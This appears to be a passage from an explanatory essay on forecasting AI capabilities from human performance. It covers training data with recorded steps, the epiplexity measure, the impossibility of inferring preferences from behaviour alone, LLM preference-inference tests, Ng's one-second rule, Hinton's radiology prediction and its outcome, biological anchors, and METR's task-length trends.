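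### What finished work leaves out

Steps can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs, which is a separate benefit from making the search easier. Suppose that a wrong rule gives the right answer 99% of the time. The chance that it survives 100 examples without a mistake is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

If the wrong rule's steps differ from the correct ones half the time, the chance that it matches ten worked solutions in a row is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. *CoT Information* (2025) generalizes this into a measure of how much a recorded chain of steps adds to an answer. The measure depends on the task, and steps that every plausible wrong rule would also produce add nothing.

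Many archives contain only finished work. A hospital stores the X-ray and the diagnosis but not what the radiologist looked at or ruled out. A journal prints the proof without the failed attempts, and a company keeps the signed contract but perhaps not the drafts. People's ability to produce this work is therefore weak evidence that a machine can learn to produce it from the archive. A forecaster should ask whether the record includes drafts, corrections and intermediate steps and, if not, whether someone could start collecting them. Experts can't always supply the steps afterwards, because they often don't know how they reached an answer.

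A machine can sometimes generate the missing steps itself, as when a company trains a model on the model's own successful attempts at ARC-type puzzles. This works well when bad reasoning is unlikely to produce a correct answer, as in a long calculation. With parity, even bad reasoning gives the right answer half the time, so checking the answer hardly distinguishes good steps from bad ones. Checking a yes-or-no diagnosis has some of the same weakness.

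### Information that a learner can use

The usual measures of information ignore how much computation is needed to extract it. Claude Shannon's measure depends on how surprising the data are, given their probabilities. Andrei Kolmogorov's measure is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Suppose a function with a 128-bit key produces a million bits of replies. By Kolmogorov's measure, the replies contain very little information, since a short program with the key can print them all, but to a learner without the key they look like a million bits of noise.

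Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that depends on how much computing the learner can do. They divide the information in data into two parts. *Epiplexity* is the structure that a learner with limited computing can extract, and *time-bounded entropy* is whatever still looks random to that learner. They estimate epiplexity roughly by training a network on the data, plotting its prediction error as training proceeds, and taking the area between this curve and its final level. English text gives a large area because the error keeps falling as the network finds patterns. The replies of a keyed function give an area of about zero, as real coin tosses do.

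The order of the data can matter too. By Shannon's measure, a list of messages and their encryptions contains the same total information whichever column comes first. But a learner that sees the message first, like Bob, can calculate the encryption, while one that sees the encryption first, like Eve, can't practically recover the message.

Computing can also make barely visible information usable. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that became better than any person at board games by playing against itself. It started with the rules, which take up little space, and needed no recorded human games because it generated its own data.

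Epiplexity is closer to what a forecaster needs than the Bayes error is, because the Bayes error assumes an ideal method with unlimited computing power. But epiplexity measures all the structure in a dataset and doesn't show whether that structure is useful for a particular task. Measuring it also requires training a network, so a forecaster can't determine it in advance from human performance.

### One choice and two opposite goals

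More computing would eventually find a key, but it can't resolve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider a program meant to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. People make mistakes, so the program has to separate their goals from their errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a goal as a reward function $R$, which gives every action in every situation a value. A planner $p$ turns the reward function into behaviour, including any mistakes. The result is a policy $\pi$, a complete list of what the person does in each situation, so

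$$p(R) = \pi.$$

They make the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the program already knows the whole policy. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Suppose that a man who can have tea or coffee takes tea. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes tea and chooses well | +1 | −1 | Takes the drink with the higher value |
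| He likes coffee and always chooses badly | −1 | +1 | Takes the drink with the lower value |
| He doesn't care and always takes tea | 0 | 0 | Ignores the values |

Watching him longer doesn't help. If he pays extra for tea, perhaps he loves it, or perhaps he hates it and is also bad with money. In general, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

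$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A perfectly anti-rational person with the opposite goal does exactly the same things in every situation.

Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that helped CompressARC solve puzzles, does not rule out the second explanation. Turning a planner and a reward function into their opposites takes only a few extra symbols in any reasonable programming language, so the two explanations are almost equally simple, though most people would reject the second as absurdly complicated.

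The third explanation causes more trouble. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. "He does what he does and wants nothing" adds almost nothing to this minimum. The same is true of "he wants to do exactly what he does", which counts every missed train as a success. The true explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which people offer more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number. The true explanation would have to include how strong the effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that it is therefore longer than the useless explanations, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer.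 They offer this last step as a conjecture, while the result about opposite goals has a proof.

The explanations predict the same behaviour, but an assistant that accepts the first will bring the man tea, and one that accepts the second will bring him coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever such an assistant does, there is some goal that fits the behaviour under which its mistake would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

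One objection is that there may be no fact about which goals a person has. Some philosophers treat goals mainly as a way to predict and explain what people do, and on that view two descriptions that make the same predictions are equally good. But the man presumably enjoys his tea or doesn't, and most people care about that when they decide what to give him. Brain measurements might help, though researchers would still have to assume which brain activity is enjoyment.

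### What people assume about each other

People do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable choice. In the terms used for the ARC puzzles, these assumptions are prior knowledge.

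Engineers can build such assumptions into a program. A common one is that people usually choose what they value more but sometimes slip at random:

$$P(\text{tea}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\text{tea})}}{e^{\beta R(\text{tea})} + e^{\beta R(\text{coffee})}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. The man takes tea 88% of the time either with the values in the first row of the table and $\beta = 1$, or with the values in the second row and $\beta = -1$. Assuming that $\beta$ is positive rules out the anti-rational coffee lover, so that part of the problem needs only one extra piece of information.

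Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to account for. Under this formula, someone who vows every morning to quit smoking but lights a cigarette every evening will seem to strongly want to smoke. False beliefs cause similar trouble, since the man may take tea only because he thinks the coffee machine is broken. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that differences between an agent's picture of the world and the real world strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

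Written language gives a learner more evidence of people's goals. Novels, letters and advice columns describe what people did, what they wanted and where they went wrong. The smoker's diary may say that she regrets every cigarette. Such text pairs behaviour with other people's explanations of it, so a language model trained on it can learn which explanation a reader would find natural. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a smaller version of this approach, where a program estimates how much people care about price, carrier and other features of a flight from what they say when booking it.

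This doesn't contradict the proof, because speaking and writing are also behaviour. An anti-rational coffee lover would say that he likes tea. Text helps only a learner that assumes people mean roughly what they say, or that aims to reproduce human judgements rather than discover the truth behind them. Human judgements are good enough for many purposes. But they vary between cultures, and psychologists have only recently discovered many human biases, so a model that learned from text would presumably share many of our blind spots.

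People may also understand others partly by imagining what they themselves would want. This works because people are alike, so it may work less well for a machine. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five language models choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or did surprisingly badly. A model that used its own choices to predict a person's would often have been wrong.

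### How well language models infer preferences

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) reports that language models can generally uncover a user's unstated preferences through conversation, but that their success varies greatly with the task. In the tests, another language model played the user, so the preferences may have been easier to detect than a real person's.

*CUPID* (2025) tests whether models can work out from earlier conversations what a user wants in a particular context. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of inferred preferences that were right with the share of real preferences the model found. No model scored above 60%, and most scored under 50%. They often missed the relevant conversations or relied too much on the most recent ones. Even when they saw only the relevant conversations, under 70% of the preferences they inferred were right. These figures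 date from August 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

Models can also use a sound method and reach the wrong conclusion. In *Blocks World*, a standard test, a program is given some of the moves in stacking a set of blocks and has to identify the final arrangement the builder is aiming for. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that treated the moves as part of a plan and looked for the goal that fitted them best, but often chose the wrong goal.

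Training helps, and the form of the training data matters. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied small models that recommend flights to a simulated user with fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user chose. An ideal assistant would start with a probability for every possible set of preferences and use Bayes' rule to update those probabilities after each choice.

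Without special training, the main model agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Training on the user's actual choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the ideal assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. Those recommendations are sometimes wrong, but they reflect the evidence so far, while the user's choice may depend on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred. However, the comparison favours the model trained on the recommendations, because the test measured agreement with the same assistant it had learned to imitate.

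The simulated user also always chose the flight it most preferred, except in some tests where the researchers added random choices. The task therefore assumes that people want what they choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a program can't get this assumption from behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together, but it assumes a mathematical form for each. Its subjects were language models told to play people with 24 different sets of preferences. The preferences they revealed in standard questionnaires and tasks didn't consistently explain how they acted in strategic games.

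A better test of whether a model can tell a wish from a mistake would use recordings of real people who later said which of their choices they regretted. Other people could watch the same recordings to provide a human baseline. The test would still rely on self-reports, but friends also usually learn from these that they have misjudged each other.

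## Forecasts built on human ability

Andrew Ng gave business executives a forecasting rule in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (2016). If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, he wrote, AI can probably automate it "either now or in the near future". His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour in security video, deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding and removing abusive posts.

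Ng's rule was about speed, but he also warned that the systems of the time needed a huge number of labelled examples, such as tens or hundreds of thousands of pictures for a program that tags people in photos, or tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio for speech recognition. He also told executives to choose the input and the desired response carefully. With these additions, the rule comes fairly close to requiring the right input and recorded knowledge.

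The one-second limit has a plausible basis. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a quick judgement can't involve more than a few hundred steps in a row, and a network with many layers can perform a similar number. But this argument only covers the computing needed to use a skill, not to learn it. People recognise a friend's face in well under a second because they have spent years looking at faces.

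### The rule's record

The table scores the rule on two of Ng's examples and several other tasks.

| Task | Time a person needs | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging people in photographs | Under a second | In everyday use by 2016 |
| Removing abusive posts | Often under a second | Make most moderation decisions on the largest platforms |
| Seeing that a car is about to hit a pedestrian | Under a second | Waymo's driverless cars do it, with lidar and radar as well as cameras |
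| Noticing that glare or fog hides the road | Under a second | Tesla's software missed it in crashes that NHTSA reviewed |
| Feeling a held object start to slip | Under a second | Many robots have no sensor for it |
| Solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle | Three or four minutes | GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% |
| Translating 100 short sentences using a Kalamang grammar | Weeks | Gemini 1.5 Pro tied with the human learner in one direction |

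Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. These figures don't show how many decisions were correct, and many may concern obvious spam. Ng's other example, suspicious behaviour on video, is hard to score because people disagree about what counts as suspicious.

Ng's rule did well where companies had large collections of labelled examples. Glare and slipping objects are possible counterexamples. A robot without touch sensors lacks the input to detect slipping, and Ng might fairly say that feeling an object slip isn't a mental task. Glare is a better counterexample because a driver notices it by looking, but one company's software can't show that the task is hard for AI in general. The rule is also hard to refute because it sets no date for "the near future".

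The last two rows are consistent with Ng's claim, which was only that quick tasks were good candidates, but they contradict anyone who took one second as the limit of what AI could do. Ege Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that the table of important AI capabilities in Ng's article left out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics.

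### Hinton and the radiologists

Also in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He thought it "completely obvious" that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, found the argument compelling at the time. He now distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. The advice depended on hospitals, insurers and patients, which Hinton knew much less about. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

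The advice was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs.

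The prediction about images was much more accurate, at least for common findings. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared 227 professional radiologists with a program from 2019 that had learned from about 250,000 chest X-rays. Both judged whether patients had cloudy patches in the lungs or an abnormality of the heart and central chest, and both were scored by their agreement with five experienced chest specialists. The program's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. On these two findings, Hinton's forecast came true within about three years.

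Progress took much longer on difficult cases. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models on 50 cases that radiologists find hard. Qualified radiologists got 83% right and trainees 45%. GPT-5 got 30%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, released that November, got 51% or 57% depending on how the researchers ran it.

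A second version in 2026 had 200 cases and also had readers rate their confidence. A confident right answer earned full marks, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Ten years after Hinton spoke, the strongest models were nearly as accurate as radiologists on hard images, but their confidence was a less reliable guide to whether they were right.

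Writing a whole report is even harder. Mall and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the software, cite an independent 2025 evaluation in which reviewers found the program's draft reports acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

### Why there are still radiologists

One explanation is that radiologists have information about the patient that the software isn't given. *Phronesis of AI in radiology* (2018) gives the example of a shadow on an X-ray that suggests a partly collapsed lung if the patient has recently had a breathing tube, but pneumonia if the patient has a fever. A program that gets only the image doesn't meet the same-input condition.

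Agarwal and colleagues measured how much this matters by showing radiologists some cases with only the X-ray and others with the clinical history as well, including the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history brought their judgements 4.0% closer to the specialists'. Their average distance from the specialists was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the history reduced it by roughly 0.01. Even an ideal combination of the program's prediction and the judgement of a radiologist who had the history would have reached an AUC of only 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the program alone.

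That is a small effect for such a common explanation. It may be larger in ordinary practice, because none of these patients had earlier X-rays to compare, and two broad findings leave out many diagnoses that depend on the patient's history. Software can also receive that history, and Mall and colleagues built their newer model to read clinical notes and earlier images. When a model lacks context, that is partly because its developers chose not to include it in the input.

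Radiologists may not even use the context well once they have a program's predictions. In the experiment, seeing the predictions didn't improve their average performance, although the predictions were better than most of their own. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports that clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most valuable, but that this pattern reversed when they also saw the AI's predictions.

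Training data limits what radiology models can do. Mousa says that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans that American hospitals perform. Rare conditions have too few labelled images, and a model's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans it wasn't trained on. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Radiologists can read all these scans, but that didn't show that the archives contained enough examples of each for a model to learn from.

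Rules and insurance limit the use of software even where it works. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The regulator sets a much higher standard for software that works alone, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover it. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* disputes this, but his claim shows that some employers regard the rules as the obstacle.

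Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching, though a radiologist who works from home probably reads images for most of the day. Imaging caseloads also grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

These two facts can't explain the outcome by themselves. Suppose that in 2018 AI had taken over all the reading, and the other 64% of the work had then grown in line with caseloads. The work left for people would be

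$$0.64 \times 1.25 = 0.80,$$

a fifth less than before. Since the number of radiologists rose instead, people must still be doing most of the reading. The reasons are probably the rules, the gaps in what software can recognise, and its unreliability on hard cases, with missing clinical history some way behind.

Hospitals use the software as an adviser. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans with a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. This doesn't show that the program was accurate, because the radiologists may simply have grown used to it. When they diagnosed a clot that the program had not flagged, both they and the program found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans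 within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses were presumably wrong, though treatment can also clear a clot in that time.

### A lifetime as a yardstick

Other forecasters use human ability to estimate how much computation a machine will need. In a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimates are known as biological anchors because most of them start from facts about brains and evolution.

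The simplest anchor is the computing that a brain does while a person grows up. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. If the brain does the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ FLOP a second, and an adult of about thirty has lived for about $10^9$ seconds, the total is

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Her highest anchor was all the computing that nervous systems have done during evolution, about $10^{41}$ FLOP. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between. For these, she started from a network about as capable as the brain and estimated how much training a network of that size would need with 2020 methods.

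Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, defended the lifetime anchor in 2021 by comparing brains with birds. The Wright brothers flew at about the time that engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, though someone in 1900 could have argued that flying machines were far off because birds are complicated and nobody understood how they soar or steer. Kokotajlo guessed this relation between engine power and flight before he collected the data. He thinks the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build, because evolution produces complicated, efficient designs even when cruder ones would serve human purposes. With enough computing power, engineers could make do with a cruder design.

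This is a good reply to people who only list things the brain does that networks don't. It gives much less support to the figure of $10^{24}$, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that the case of flight is weak evidence. Flight is also a favourable example, because it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests there are many ways to achieve it. Nuclear fusion is a less favourable one, since stars show that it can release energy, but nobody has built a fusion power station after decades of work.

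The main objection to the anchor is that evolution did part of the learning before birth, so a machine may need more than a lifetime's worth of computing. Kokotajlo answers that a critic has to show both that machines need to learn from as little data as people do and that nobody will soon find out how to make them do so. He thinks someone could make that case but wasn't convinced by the version he sketched.

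Erdil wrote in March 2025 that the leading training runs had passed the $10^{24}$ FLOP mark about two years earlier. Human-level AI didn't follow at once, so that much computing wasn't enough with the methods of the time. But AI has progressed rapidly since then, roughly as Kokotajlo's side expected, because they had allowed a few years for working out the details. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. Kokotajlo later wrote that he still endorsed his argument and mainly regretted a mistake about how helicopters balance. His later forecasts, including the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, rely more on the length of the tasks a machine can complete.

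### How long the task takes people

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, developed that measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes and seldom completed those that took more than four hours. The researchers fitted each model's results with a curve that amounts to

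$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time.

Longer tasks might be harder because they leave more time for a fatal mistake. If a model has a 1% chance of making one in each minute's worth of work, its chance of getting through 69 minutes is $0.99^{69}$, or about 50%. Halving the rate of mistakes would double the length of task it can complete half the time. Real tasks aren't so uniform, and models can often correct their mistakes.

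Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a figure that Ng later showed to his students at Stanford. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The latest reliable value is probably the one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about 12 hours. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

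Ng's rule and METR's curve both predict machine performance from how long a task takes a person, but METR fitted its curve to results from machines. Using the curve therefore does not require assuming that a machine can do whatever a person can do in an hour. The curve describes a trend in one group of tasks, and a forecaster can trust it to the extent that new tasks resemble that group.

The time a task takes people doesn't show whether the data are sufficient to learn it. METR's tasks mostly involve programming or similar work, which offers a huge amount of text to learn from and often an automatic way to check answers. Because all the tasks share this advantage, length accounts for much of the remaining difference between them. Elsewhere, length can be a poor guide. People can find a bottle in a closed box within seconds, but a policy that has only a camera can't learn to do it. Alice,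 who has the key, decrypts a message even faster, but Eve can't learn to decrypt it without the key. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers takes a person an hour or so with pencil and paper, but a computer does it almost instantly.

The time a person takes to do a task also excludes the time they spent learning the skill. A programmer who can make a repair in an hour may have needed ten years to become that fast.

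### Forecasting from difficulty and data

Erdil accepts that extending a trend works well for tasks that machines can already do to some extent, but he objects to using their current abilities to predict progress on tasks they can't yet do at all. In 2013, for example, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers would mainly take over tasks whose rules a programmer could write out. Soon afterwards, neural networks became good at tasks whose rules nobody could write out. Economists later described AI as a machine for making predictions, before models began to write essays and draw pictures.

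For tasks beyond current machines, Erdil starts from the brain. He lists what should be enough to build a network that can do anything the brain can:

- computing power of $10^{15}$ FLOP a second while it works;
- $10^{24}$ FLOP of training;
- as much training data as a person gets in a lifetime;
- a training algorithm as good as the one evolution found, which takes up much less than 100 megabytes and far less than $10^{45}$ FLOP of search to discover.

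He thinks developers already have the first three for most tasks and lack only the algorithm. To estimate when they will find it, he assumes the search will take a total amount of computing between what they have already used and $10^{45}$, with each power of ten equally likely. If they have used $10^{30}$ and use a thousand times more by 2030, they will cover three of the remaining fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

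The 20% figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal chances, and there is little reason to prefer that assumption to others. The condition on data is also less certain to hold than Erdil suggests, because a lifetime's worth of data has to be of the right kind, and nobody has recorded what a person's hands feel over a lifetime.

His approach does better at predicting which tasks machines will master first. He expects them to reach human level soonest where they have plenty of data and people have no special inherited talent, so he expected them to match people at scientific reasoning before movement and perception. The results so far fit that order. By late 2026, models had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, while Physical Intelligence's robots had completed household chores about half the time in the published test.

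### A worked update

A forecaster can put the conditions into numbers. Suppose a hospital wants a program to detect a rare bone disease from X-rays. Let $I$ mean that the image contains enough information, $K$ that the necessary knowledge is in the training data or reaches the program in some other way, and $L$ that a practical procedure can learn the task. With invented but reasonable starting values,

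$$P(I)\,P(K \mid I)\,P(L \mid I, K) = 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.21.$$

Then the hospital tests some radiologists on the images alone, without names, histories or earlier scans, and they detect the disease reliably. By Ng's bound, the images must contain enough information to do as well as they did. The first factor rises to 1, and the product becomes

$$1 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35.$$

The most the test can do through the first factor is divide the forecast by the earlier probability that the input was sufficient, so it matters most when sufficiency was in doubt. Someone who had already put that probability at 0.95 would raise their forecast only from 0.33 to 0.35. Most people already believe that a good camera shows enough for ordinary driving, so pointing to human drivers again should hardly change their forecasts.

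Whether the second factor should change depends on how the radiologists learned. If they were students who had never heard of the disease and had studied only the hospital's 2,000 labelled images, their success would suggest that a good deal can be learned from the archive. The forecaster might raise the factor to 0.8 and the product to 0.56. The factor shouldn't go to 1, because students have eyesight and knowledge of anatomy that the program may lack. If the only people who passed were specialists with twenty years of experience elsewhere, the archive might contain little of what they knew. Lowering the factor to 0.3 would return the product to its original 0.21.

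The third factor should usually change least, because the best evidence for it comes from other machines, such as a network that has learned to detect a similar disease from a similar number of images. Recordings of how the radiologists reached each diagnosis could raise both the second and third factors.

The first factor is also 1 only for the performance the radiologists achieved. If the hospital needs half their error rate, the factor falls back below 1.

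The product leaves out programs that succeed another way, perhaps by using a cue that no radiologist has noticed. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this when the images are sufficient but the human route fails. The forecast after the test is then $0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.2 = 0.48$. Before the test it would have been $0.6 \times 0.48$, or about 0.29, because no cue can help if the images lack the information.

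These numbers are the chances of a working program, not the chances that the hospital will employ fewer radiologists. For that to happen, regulators must also approve the program, insurers must cover it, and the hospital must not fill the time saved with more scans. If the chance of all that is 0.3 once a working program exists, a 0.48 chance of a working program gives a 0.14 chance of fewer radiologists. Hinton went from a forecast about the program to one about jobs without accounting for these other conditions.
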